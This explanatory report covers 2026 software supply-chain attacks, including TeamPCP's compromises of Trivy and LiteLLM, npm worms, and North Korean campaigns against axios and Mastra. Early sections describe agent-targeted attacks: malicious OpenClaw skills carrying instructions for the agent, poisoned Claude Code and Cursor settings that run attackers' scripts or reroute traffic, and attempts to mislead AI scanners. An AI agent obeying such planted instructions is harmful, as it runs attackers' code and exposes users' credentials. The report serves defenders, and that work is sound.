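OpenClaw, an AI agent with a high level of access to the user's computer, was an early example of such a target. Users extend it with skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal reported that some packages posing as OpenClaw skills contained hidden routines that ran unauthorised code. Google said a skill with this access could download more malware or find and send out local files. It described the attacks as opportunistic but easy to prepare, which could make them attractive to many kinds of attacker. Even a legitimate skill could expose passwords to malware by handling them carelessly.

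OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub. An AI system examines what the package would do, including any instructions written for the agent, and the marketplace then approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks it. This suits the problem better than searching for known malicious code, and the same VirusTotal system identified the API-key skill that conventional engines had missed. However, the scan still relies on an AI model's judgement, and Liu and colleagues found that such judgements can differ widely between tools.

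Since the start of 2026, VirusTotal has seen a steady rise in submitted skill files with risky or malicious instructions. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra caution that not all were necessarily harmful. The total would also rise as more people write and share skills.

By the middle of the year, attackers were using coding assistants' own settings. These assistants keep instructions and configuration in hidden folders inside each project and, according to Techzine, load them automatically. Google reported in September that TeamPCP's credential stealer, Dustmaker, adds or changes files in the folders of tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Developers rarely look there, so the files are easy to overlook. SecurityBrief US reports that some of them are configuration files that get the assistant to run the attackers' scripts. TeamPCP has also tried to mislead the AI scanners that inspect its code.

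Hyrax (2026) describes a similar case from June, which the security company SafeDep examined. Attackers altered a table component for websites and four related projects so that malicious code would run as soon as a developer opened one of them. They added no dependency, so a check of newly installed packages would have found nothing. They had prepared the code for three AI coding tools and for two tools that don't need an AI model, the editor VS Code and npm's standard testing command.

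An agent's permissions therefore explain only part of its appeal to attackers, because a malicious package can already run with the developer's access during installation. The stealers that spread through LiteLLM and other packages didn't need an agent's help to find credentials. However, the agent's folders give the attacker another place to hide. A poisoned settings file can remain after the developer has deleted the malicious package, and it may reach colleagues who copy the project.

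A settings file can also be dangerous without running any malicious code. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two that sent Claude Code's traffic to little-known outside services instead of to Anthropic. The operator of such a service could read the user's prompts and source code, and could plausibly send back altered instructions while the assistant appeared to work normally.

### Are AI tools simply popular?

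Google found in May that attackers were using "traditional supply chain tactics" against AI software, which offers some support for this view. Attackers used the same methods on packages with no particular connection to AI in the debug and chalk compromise and the Shai-Hulud worm.

Criminals also target developer tools because they are popular. Between April and June 2026, a group bought search advertisements aimed at people looking for Claude Code, ChatGPT Codex, Cursor and other developer tools, and sent them to imitation download pages. teiss' *Claude feature used to trick AI developers into running malware* also lists JetBrains, whose programming tools were well known long before coding agents existed, so the advertisers seem to have picked whatever developers were searching for.

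Attackers can use the same method on very different targets, so the method doesn't reveal why they chose a particular one. A tool's popularity mostly affects how many machines an attack reaches, while the credentials it holds affect how much the attacker can earn from each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that malicious versions of two equally popular packages each run in 2,000 environments, and that a working AI key sells for $100. If the first package is a text formatter and 5% of its users' machines happen to hold such a key, the attacker can earn $10,000. If the second is an AI gateway, almost every installation holds at least one key, because the gateway needs one to reach a commercial model, and the attacker can earn about $200,000.

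Malware written for AI assistants' folders is weaker evidence of a special interest in AI than the resale of AI credentials. Attackers have always adapted their malware to widely used programs, so the assistants' popularity alone could explain this malware. Resale, however, gives TeamPCP a reason to prefer an AI gateway to an equally popular package that holds no keys. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, considers groups like TeamPCP a newer category that targets AI systems as companies build them into their operations. But TeamPCP also attacked Trivy, a security scanner, which suggests that the group chooses tools for the keys they hold, whether or not they are AI tools.

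## How do criminal groups make money from poisoned developer tools?

Criminal groups usually use poisoned developer tools to collect credentials. They then make money by selling the credentials, working with ransomware gangs, or stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private.

TeamPCP is the best-documented case, because several of the projects it compromised have published incident reports and police have charged two alleged members. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) dates the group's rise to late 2025, but the group may be older. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that the security company Oligo has traced its attacks back to 2020.

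### How one credential opened the next project

TeamPCP's best-known campaign started with the vulnerability scanner Trivy. In late February 2026, the group exploited a misconfigured workflow in the Trivy project and stole a service account's token (a service account is used by programs rather than people). Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but Otto reports that it missed some.

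According to Trivy's security advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, the project did not revoke all its old credentials at the same time after disclosing the theft on 1 March. Replacing them took a few days, and an attacker who still held a working token could have used it to steal the new ones. Aqua Security (2026) acknowledges that its early containment was incomplete and that the attackers reused their access.

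On 19 March TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy through all of the project's distribution channels at once. Otto says this put malware in thousands of build pipelines, and he lists the European Commission among the victims. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded certain Trivy images from its registry between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March. That window lasted more than three days, whereas registries removed the malicious versions of debug and chalk within hours.

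Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places four more compromises in the same campaign. A worm called CanisterWorm spread on npm, and the attackers then compromised KICS, a Checkmarx tool that checks configuration files for mistakes. They poisoned LiteLLM on 24 March and telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service, on 27 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both the LiteLLM and telnyx compromises to a token that leaked through the compromised Trivy. For the other two, the order of events alone doesn't show which stolen credentials gave the attackers access.

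LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this happened to them. Every step of LiteLLM's build pipeline ran in one shared environment, where the passwords for publishing new versions were permanently stored. The pipeline also always installed the newest version of Trivy, so when the poisoned scanner ran its routine check, it could read those passwords. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attack. If the pipeline had been set to use one specific version of Trivy, it would not have fetched the bad release, and if the scanner had run in a separate environment, it would have had no publishing passwords to read.

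LiteLLM's users then had the same problem, since many of them write software that other developers install. The condition for a worm to spread can therefore hold even when people, rather than malware, choose the next target.

### How many people installed the poisoned LiteLLM?

Dholakia and Jaff say the two malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, while PyPI says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes.

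PyPI's figure is more likely to be right, because PyPI removed the versions itself. It also recorded the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, over half an hour after LiteLLM says the packages were removed.

The download figures also suggest that the malicious versions were available for longer than 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, which would amount to only 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every user had fetched a malicious version. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000 installations, of which 119,000 is 46%. PyPI concludes that between 40 and 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

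FutureSearch's lower figure of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes also circulated widely, and Willison (2026) relayed it the next day. It is consistent with PyPI's total if it covers only part of the period.

FutureSearch was also first to report the malware to PyPI. Its engineer Callum McMahon noticed processes multiplying on his machine and investigated with Claude Code. Willison describes how Claude confirmed that a fresh download from PyPI contained the malicious file and suggested whom to contact there. PyPI received 13 reports, or about one for every 9,000 downloads. It then took another 72 minutes to quarantine the package. The telnyx versions stayed up longer, for 3 hours and 42 minutes, although PyPI's system for acting automatically on trusted researchers' reports handled that case.

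LiteLLM says that its cloud service and official container image were unaffected, because the image uses fixed versions of its components. People who used LiteLLM through other packages without knowing it had less protection. FutureSearch identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have allowed a malicious version to be installed.

The number of organisations that lost credentials is much less certain. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK warned that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent checking, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). Krebs on Security omits this warning and reports that the attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

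The figure for pipelines is more than three times the number of downloads, probably because CloudSEK counted pipelines that could have received the malicious version, whether or not they did. The malicious version could also have reached more pipelines than it had downloads, because a company can keep an internal copy of a package and supply it to many pipelines. Police later estimated that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations, which is also hard to reconcile with 2,500 for LiteLLM alone.

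### The May worm and GitHub's code

On 11 May, researchers at Aikido discovered a new worm, which they called Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM reports that the attackers published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. Otto reports that the npm packages included popular libraries from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, and from the automation company UiPath.

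A week later GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, found that an employee had installed a poisoned extension for VS Code. The intruder copied thousands of GitHub's internal repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and history. TeamPCP claimed to have at least 3,800 of them.

Criminals often exaggerate such claims, but GitHub's statement, *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories* (Wales, 2026), called the number "directionally consistent" with the company's investigation so far. GitHub believed the theft was limited to its own internal repositories and did not formally attribute the intrusion to TeamPCP at the time.

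An add-on installed on one employee's machine exposed GitHub's internal code, even though GitHub employs many security specialists and owns npm, one of the registries that these worms attack.

### From stolen access to money

At a press conference in August 2026, Commander Graeme Marshall of the Australian Federal Police (AFP) said a group with this kind of access could sell it to another group, copy personal data, or lock up an organisation's systems and demand a ransom (transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). He was describing possibilities, and the public evidence for each is uneven.

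Selling access is the method with the best evidence. Google has reported that TeamPCP sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals and works with ransomware and extortion gangs. This division of labour is common in cybercrime, where specialists called initial access brokers break into systems and sell the access to customers who carry out the rest of the attack.

Selling access makes particular sense for a supply-chain attacker, who ends up with far more victims than a small group can handle. Police allege that TeamPCP took more than 500,000 credentials from over 1,000 organisations. If the group had ten members and each could work through two victims a week (both numbers are invented for illustration), they would need 50 weeks to get through 1,000 victims. Many of the credentials would stop working long before then as victims replaced them. Selling most of the access early, even at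 a low price, could therefore bring in more than keeping it.

Krebs on Security describes people who might buy it. TeamPCP and several other groups spent months talking daily on a chat server called Cybercats. One of its administrators, a close associate of TeamPCP, uses the same alias as a data broker who has been selling files stolen from car makers, including BMW and Toyota. Another administrator shares an alias with whoever runs Fulcrumsec, an extortion group that has claimed attacks on the drug company Novo Nordisk and the data broker LexisNexis. Krebs says these groups have occasionally worked together on supply-chain and extortion attacks, but that doesn't establish that a poisoned package gave anyone access to these companies.

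#### Data for sale

Attackers can extort a company without ransomware by copying its files and threatening to publish them, usually on a website set up for the purpose. Backups, which protect a company when its files are locked, don't help against this threat.

If the owner of stolen data won't pay for it, criminal groups can sell it to someone else. TeamPCP tried to sell GitHub's code for $50,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker group hits 3,800 internal GitHub repositories via poisoned developer plugin*. That is about $13 per repository, a low price for a major company's internal code.

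One reason may be that the most valuable part of the stolen data was already losing its value. Repositories often contain passwords and keys left there by mistake, which are worth more to a criminal than most of the code around them. GitHub had replaced its critical passwords and keys by the time it confirmed the theft. That left source code, which another criminal could search for weaknesses but no legitimate company could openly buy. The $50,000 was also only an asking price.

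#### Using somebody else's AI account

A second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, shows how quickly criminals can exploit stolen credentials. The attacker has not been identified, so this isn't evidence about TeamPCP. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the malicious version's appearance, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to find out which AI models each account could use.

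Wiz calls this pattern LLMjacking. Criminals run AI models through a stolen cloud account. They can use the models themselves or resell the access at a discount, since the account's owner pays for the usage. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, so there is no figure for what the attacker earned.

LiteLLM's own investigation found the same interest in AI. The attacker had broken into several of the company's internal systems before publishing anything, and *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI providers. This search is stronger evidence of a specific interest in AI than the choice of an AI gateway as a target.

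#### What did TeamPCP earn?

Nobody has published a reliable total of the group's income. One of the two defendants in Australia is charged with an offence concerning proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, but that amount is the threshold for the offence, not an estimate of what the group earned.

The victims' costs are clearer, though Marshall's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for the worldwide cleanup is only an estimate. At $200 million, the bottom of that range, the cost would be about $200,000 for each of 1,000 organisations. Much of that probably pays for engineers to find out what the malware could reach and replace every credential there, which an organisation has to do whether or not criminals use what they took. As in the attack on debug and chalk, the cost to victims therefore gives almost no indication of what the attackers earned.

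### A contest scored by downloads

In May 2026, the source code for the third version of Shai-Hulud appeared online. Soon afterwards, TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack using the code. According to Krebs on Security, the contest rules scored entrants by the weekly and monthly downloads of the packages they compromised, which encouraged them to target the most popular libraries.

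Scoring entrants by downloads is convenient because the organisers don't have to trust the entrants' own claims. But the contest rewarded potential reach rather than actual reach, and entrants could win without obtaining anything valuable.

The threat-monitoring company Dataminr, which Krebs quotes, found that TeamPCP intended to buy "all meaningful access" that contest entrants obtained, separately from the prize. TeamPCP compared the prize to a "participation trophy" and promised much more for a good find. Dataminr concluded that the contest's real purpose was to recruit talent and acquire access in bulk.

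The contest was cheap for TeamPCP. Entrants would do the work and take most of the risk of getting caught, and the group could buy only the results it wanted. A thousand dollars is very little for weeks of skilled work, so the contest would mainly have attracted people who also hoped for a sale, a reputation or a place in the group.

#### Who wrote the first worm?

It is not publicly settled who wrote the first version of Shai-Hulud, the worm that spread through npm in September 2025. News reports often call it TeamPCP's worm, but Krebs on Security says only that members of the group made headlines by using a worm of that name.

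The police haven't settled this question either. When a reporter asked whether the suspects had created the malicious code or only used it, Marshall replied that police would allege the syndicate developed the malware, but he didn't say which malware. The FBI's representative had just dated the attack they were discussing to March 2026, six months after the first worm.

Later versions of Shai-Hulud don't show who was responsible, because other programmers can reuse both the name and the method. The code appeared online in May, and since then a Shai-Hulud infection has been even weaker evidence that TeamPCP carried out the attack.

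### The Australian charges

Police arrested two men in Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. The AFP and the FBI had begun parallel investigations in April, after several security companies gave them information about the group. Marshall said these were the first arrests in the case and that more could follow.

The younger man faces eight charges, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). They include unauthorised modification of data, supplying and possessing data to commit a computer offence, and failing to comply with an order to hand over device passwords. The older man faces six related charges. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in the group and received cryptocurrency for their roles. The maximum sentences total 82 years, 56 for the younger man and 26 for the older, but courts often let a person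 serve several sentences at the same time.

No court had tested these allegations when police announced the charges. The police totals are also estimates. Marshall said the malicious code "potentially compromised" more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of more than half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. He expected to find more victims, since officers had seized 100 terabytes from one address alone and had not finished reviewing it.

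Police accounts of the scale differ. *Australian Police Charge Two Over TeamPCP Credential Theft* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a written statement in which the AFP described a plan to rob "thousands of global businesses". At a press conference the same day, police gave a figure of over 1,000 organisations. Both could be true if thousands installed the malicious software and police have so far linked about 1,000 to a possible break-in, but police did not explain the difference.

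#### A gang with a leader, or a group of peers?

The authorities and the researchers also describe the group differently. The FBI's representative called the 21-year-old its alleged leader. When a reporter asked Marshall to confirm this, he would say only that both men were alleged members, but he called TeamPCP a "highly organised syndicate".

Austin Larsen, a principal threat analyst at Google, told Krebs on Security that TeamPCP is a "peer community" of people with their own skills, "not a structured criminal crew with a single operator". But he also thought it had "one clear center of gravity", which Krebs identifies as the person who created the Cybercats server. That person is not one of the two men charged.

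Both descriptions may be partly right. A small group with its own leader might have run the campaign that began in March, while its members also belonged to a wider circle that traded access and occasionally worked together. If one leader ran most of the attacks, his arrest should stop most of them, but in a community of peers, the others can carry on after the arrests. The FBI says it is investigating further suspects in several countries.

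### Did the arrests reduce attacks?

The ChainDrop worm appeared at the beginning of August, three weeks before the arrests, so it can't show whether the attacks continued after them, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they did.

*Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) ("New ChainDrop Worm Hits More Than 400 NPM Packages") reports that the worm began with keyv, a small data-storage tool downloaded 154 million times a week. The attackers compromised keyv's automated release process and published a malicious version through a channel that npm trusts. On each infected machine, the worm searched more than 140 locations for credentials. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of that developer's own packages. It also changed the settings of Claude Code, VS Code and GitHub Copilot to stay on the machine.

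#### How many packages did ChainDrop infect?

Early reports disagree on how many npm packages the ChainDrop worm poisoned. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports more than 1,300, based on a count by Aikido.

The difference probably comes from counting different things. The security company StepSecurity found that the worm had published 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, an average of about five per package. Aikido's figure of 1,300 falls between those totals and may be an early count of releases that somebody then reported as packages, though this is a guess. StepSecurity's 444 is the safer figure for packages because the company counted packages and releases separately.

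The "two billion monthly installs" figure needs similar care. Three packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, have a combined 451.5 million downloads a week, or about 1.9 billion a month. The other 441 packages add very little. The three have almost identical figures, between 147 and 154 million downloads a week each, probably because one installation often includes all of them. The number of separate installations may therefore be closer to a third of the headline figure, and most of those would have been of older, harmless versions.

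#### After August

The first known return of Shai-Hulud came less than two weeks after the arrests. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that Aikido found a familiar version of the worm in four npm releases in early September, after a gap of 111 days.

The arrests don't explain that gap, because this version disappeared around 20 May, 111 days before early September and three months before the first arrest. It returned with only four releases, compared with ChainDrop's 2,212. Registries may have become better at catching known code, or whoever released this version may have been less capable.

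By September, the malware had expanded its search for credentials to 469 locations, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). The poisoned MemOS packages appeared that month.

In October, a new variant of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared in the official package of Tensorlake, an AI infrastructure company. Antipov (2026) reports that revoking a stolen key could trigger the destruction of the victim's files (*Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, "Shai-Hulud Came Through the Front Door: The Official Tensorlake Became a Worm"). This is dangerous because most victims are told to revoke stolen keys first. By the time an attacker compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October, Trent (2026) was describing such worms as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain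 Worms Are Now Routine*.

The arrests did not stop supply-chain attacks, but it is harder to tell whether they reduced them. There are only a handful of large attacks to compare, and there might have been more without the arrests. The two men may also have done a large share of TeamPCP's work, in which case the arrests could have ended that group's campaign without much effect on other groups.

The arrests will probably have a limited effect, since anyone can use the published worm and the contest had invited strangers to try it. Charlie Eriksen, the lead malware researcher at Aikido, called the arrests a relief but told Otto that "there will be another TeamPCP", because the conditions that produced the group haven't changed.

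An arrest doesn't cancel stolen credentials either. They work until their owners revoke them, and owners can be slow, as in the second LiteLLM attack. In May a LiteLLM employee accidentally published the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code.

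Wang reports that the attacker used that token to extract more secrets from the company's build pipelines, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. LiteLLM normally requires an engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve it. That week, it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Many of the half a million credentials that police attribute to TeamPCP could be just as useful to someone else if their owners have not revoked them.

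## Why does North Korea compromise open-source software?

North Korea compromises open-source packages mainly to steal cryptocurrency. A developer's computer may hold cryptocurrency wallets or give access to the systems of a company that manages wallets for other people. North Korean groups also approach developers directly, using fake job interviews and video calls. In addition, North Korean workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names.

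### Why a state steals cryptocurrency

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test. In 2017 it banned several of the country's main exports, including coal, iron and textiles. Most foreign banks refuse to handle North Korean payments. The government needs a source of foreign money that doesn't depend on willing customers or banks, and stolen cryptocurrency is one because thieves can move it without a bank.

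The US government says this money pays for weapons. The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) quotes an FBI director, Brett Leatherman, as saying the regime relies on large-scale cryptocurrency theft to fund its weapons programme. It would be hard to prove that a particular theft paid for a particular missile, because a government can spend stolen money on anything.

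However, the way North Korea organises the thefts supports the claim. In September 2026, agencies from the United States, Japan, Australia and Germany published a joint advisory on a campaign of fake job interviews. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the advisory, a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department runs this campaign and several of the schemes that place IT workers abroad. The department, which belongs to the ruling party, therefore raises money as well as overseeing arms production.

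Experts told Greig's news service that several other government departments run their own teams, which earn money from ordinary IT work, cryptocurrency theft and extortion. This may be one reason researchers track so many North Korean groups.

### How much has North Korea stolen?

North Korea has stolen an estimated $13 billion in recent years, roughly half of it in one theft in October 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Links North Korea's TraderTraitor to Record $6.43 Billion Binance Crypto Heist* (2026) reports that the FBI blames the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on TraderTraitor, a group that researchers track separately from Sapphire Sleet. The analysis firm Elliptic estimated that North Korea had already stolen over $6.5 billion in recent years and said the Binance theft almost doubled that total. The previous record was $1.46 billion, stolen from the exchange Bybit in February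 2025.

A few very large thefts account for most of the money. The Record cites estimates by Chainalysis, another analysis firm, of $660.5 million for 2023 and $1.34 billion across 47 incidents for 2024. The Binance theft alone was nearly five times as large as the 2024 figure.

North Korea won't be able to spend all of the Binance money. Companies and networks that can block stolen coins, including the coin issuers Tether and Circle, froze $2.85 billion of it. The US Justice Department later obtained court orders covering $1.2 billion, according to *FBI disrupts intricate North Korean fake-call scheme tied to $400M in crypto* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the frozen money already included that sum, the thieves still controlled about $3.6 billion. The FBI saw them converting the stolen assets mainly into ether, probably because ether has no issuer that can freeze it.

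The thieves targeted Binance directly. They did not need to go through a popular package, because a thief can identify an exchange as a target in advance. According to the company's account in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), the hackers spent months infiltrating its systems using fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's internal AI tools. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* identifies the tampered tool as a malicious download of Homebrew, which many Mac developers use to install software.

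### The first known attempt

AWS traces Sapphire Sleet's package compromises to March 2025, when the group put a malicious file into a little-used npm package called typo-crypto. The file imitated a well-known library and did nothing until it received a particular input. It then downloaded more malware for the victim's operating system. AWS has not explained how the group gained access to the package. In August 2026, AWS corrected its post to clarify that its account of the group deceiving maintainers applied only to the later attacks on debug, chalk and axios.

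AWS thinks typo-crypto was probably a trial, because few people downloaded it and the group later used similar techniques on much more popular packages. This is plausible, but the attackers may instead have hoped for more victims and failed to get them.

Having few downloads helped the malware stay hidden. AWS found it only while investigating the axios attack, a year after the group had planted it. By contrast, axios users reported the malicious versions of axios in less than an hour.

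### The axios compromise

Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web, and it gets more than 100 million downloads a week. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of how attackers took over his computer in March 2026. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the main parts.

About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a workspace on Slack, a chat service for companies, where they shared LinkedIn posts that seemed to come from the company. The workspace also had profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers, which Saayman presumes were fake.

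The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people appeared to attend. During the call, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update because he assumed it was related to Teams. The program he installed gave the attackers remote control of his machine and access to his npm credentials.

#### A trick that had already made money

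The group that Google blames for the axios attack had been using fake calls to rob people in the cryptocurrency business. The FBI calls this scheme FaceStealer and says it brought in more than $400 million in the 18 months to November 2026.

A FaceStealer invitation comes from an earlier victim's stolen account. When the target joins the call, the attackers play real webcam footage of someone the target knows, recorded during a previous call. After a few seconds, they show a false error message that nobody can hear the target, with a link that supposedly fixes the problem but leads to malware. The attackers also record the target, so they can use each victim's account and video to deceive the next.

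*FBI Disrupts North Korean FaceStealer Scheme Behind $400M Crypto Theft* (Ahmed, 2026) lists open-source maintainers as well as cryptocurrency owners among the North Korean group's targets. The group already knew how to deceive one person on a video call, and using that skill to take over a maintainer's account gave it access to a very large number of machines.

#### Three hours on npm

The attackers published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a second, for users of an older release series, at about 01:00. As in the later attack on Mastra, the malware was in an extra dependency, and the attackers had published an earlier version of that dependency the day before.

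Outsiders noticed the attack at about 01:00 and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. At 01:38 another maintainer drew attention to the deleted warnings and contacted npm. Datadog Security Labs explains that this maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so could not shut the attackers out or stop them from undoing repairs.

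npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, by Saayman's account. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, put the end at 03:20. The first version was therefore available for almost three hours, and more than half of that time came after a maintainer had alerted npm.

#### What it installed

Larsen and colleagues at Google found that the malicious versions installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux machines. The backdoor contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions. It let the attackers list the files on a machine, see which programs were running, and run programs of their own.

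A backdoor takes more effort to use than a credential stealer like the one in LiteLLM, because someone has to decide what to do with each machine. But it suits attackers who expect most of their victims to be worthless and a few to be extremely valuable. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly distinguishes criminals, who release supply-chain worms for opportunistic theft, from North Korean groups, which use registries to get into company networks.

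#### Who was affected

*North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack*, from the news site Axios (unrelated to the axios package), gives early estimates by Wiz that about 80% of cloud and code environments contained axios. Wiz had seen the malicious versions in roughly 3% of the environments it scanned. The equivalent figure for debug and chalk was at least 10%, but the axios malware ran during installation, so the 3% is much closer to that attack's actual reach than the 10% is for debug and chalk. TrendAI saw signs of the axios attack in nine industries, including government, finance and healthcare.

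OpenAI was among the companies affected. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that an automated process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios. The process had access to a certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. With a stolen copy, the attackers could have made malware look like ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

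OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably had not obtained the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran relative to the other steps. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or OpenAI's intellectual property.

### Mastra and the Rust packages

Microsoft has high confidence that Sapphire Sleet carried out the June 2026 attack on Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (Palmer, 2026) notes that Microsoft did not explain how the attackers took over the maintainer's account.

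The attackers released the malicious version of their look-alike date library at 01:01 UTC on 17 June and began publishing infected Mastra packages 19 minutes later. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports 141 packages in 45 minutes, or about one every 19 seconds, which suggests that they had automated the work.

According to Microsoft, the malware checked each machine's browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and copied the browsing history. It also reported the installed applications, which could help the attackers identify security products and valuable victims.

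Microsoft saw the attackers go on to install a second backdoor on selected machines, which it calls high-value targets, and take steps to keep full control of them after a restart. It did not say who the targets were or what the attackers took from them.

Two months later, an attacker took over the account of someone who maintains packages for the programming language Rust. Poireault (2026), in *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack*, reports that malicious versions of three packages, arrayref, internment and append-only-vec, appeared on Rust's registry on 20 August. The attacker again added a look-alike dependency, which ran while a project was being compiled, so it could infect the computer of a developer who never used the finished program. The malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, developers' credentials and passwords saved in browsers. Wiz linked the attack to North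 Korea because the servers and network traffic resembled those in the axios and Mastra attacks.

Wiz also found arrayref, though not necessarily the malicious version, in about 75% of cloud environments that run Rust applications. Arrayref had about 246 million downloads in its entire history, a total that axios reaches in less than three weeks. But developers write a lot of blockchain software in Rust, so the attacker may have accepted fewer victims for a better chance of finding wallets.

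TraderTraitor, the group blamed for the Binance theft, has also used poisoned developer tools. The Hacker News reports that it distributed malware through add-ons for Terraform, a program that engineers use to set up cloud systems. These engineers usually have powerful credentials for their company's cloud.

The companies that investigated the axios, Mastra and Rust package compromises have not said how much money was stolen through them. The debug and chalk attack, which AWS also attributes to Sapphire Sleet, earned almost nothing. The large sums North Korea is known to have stolen came from deceiving selected people, so it is unclear whether package compromises have earned more than they cost. The compromises may also have led to thefts that investigators have not connected to them.

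### Campaigns against developers

#### Fake job interviews

The joint advisory of September 2026 describes the group WaterPlum, whose campaign is also known as Contagious Interview. WaterPlum's members pose as AI or blockchain companies and contact web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists through social media and freelance sites. During the interview process, they tell applicants to download files that contain malware.

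Greig reports that WaterPlum infected at least 30,000 devices in 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026, and took money or credentials from about 7,000 wallets. *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026) puts the total stolen at $10.7 million, or about $1,500 per wallet and $360 per infected device. The Binance theft brought in 600 times as much.

The $10.7 million probably understates the campaign's value to North Korea. Investigators of a similar campaign found that the hackers kept access to a victim's device in the hope that the person would join another technology company. That might give the hackers access to the new employer's systems too. The Binance theft also began with fake interviews, although the FBI attributes it to TraderTraitor, not WaterPlum.

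#### PolinRider

Researchers think a related campaign, PolinRider, uses developers' infected machines to infect other people's code. The attackers steal a developer's GitHub token and add malware to the repositories the developer can change. They sometimes rewrite a project's commit history, which makes the change harder to notice. They also hijack maintainers' accounts to publish malicious packages.

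The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that SafeDep found one type of malicious Python file in 375 public repositories belonging to 260 accounts. The larger number in the headline presumably covers every type of malware in the campaign.

Neither number shows how many machines PolinRider infected. Many GitHub repositories are used only by their owners, and SafeDep found no sign that the Python file had spread through PyPI or npm. Somebody would have to copy one of the projects and run it to be infected. A single repository probably reaches far fewer people than a compromised package such as axios. But people who copy a project to work on it are likely to be developers, and may have tokens that attackers can steal.

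Once on a machine, the malware tampers with the programs the developer uses most, including the AI code editors Cursor and Google Antigravity. There is evidence that the campaign began in February 2025, a month before the typo-crypto compromise.

#### Remote IT workers

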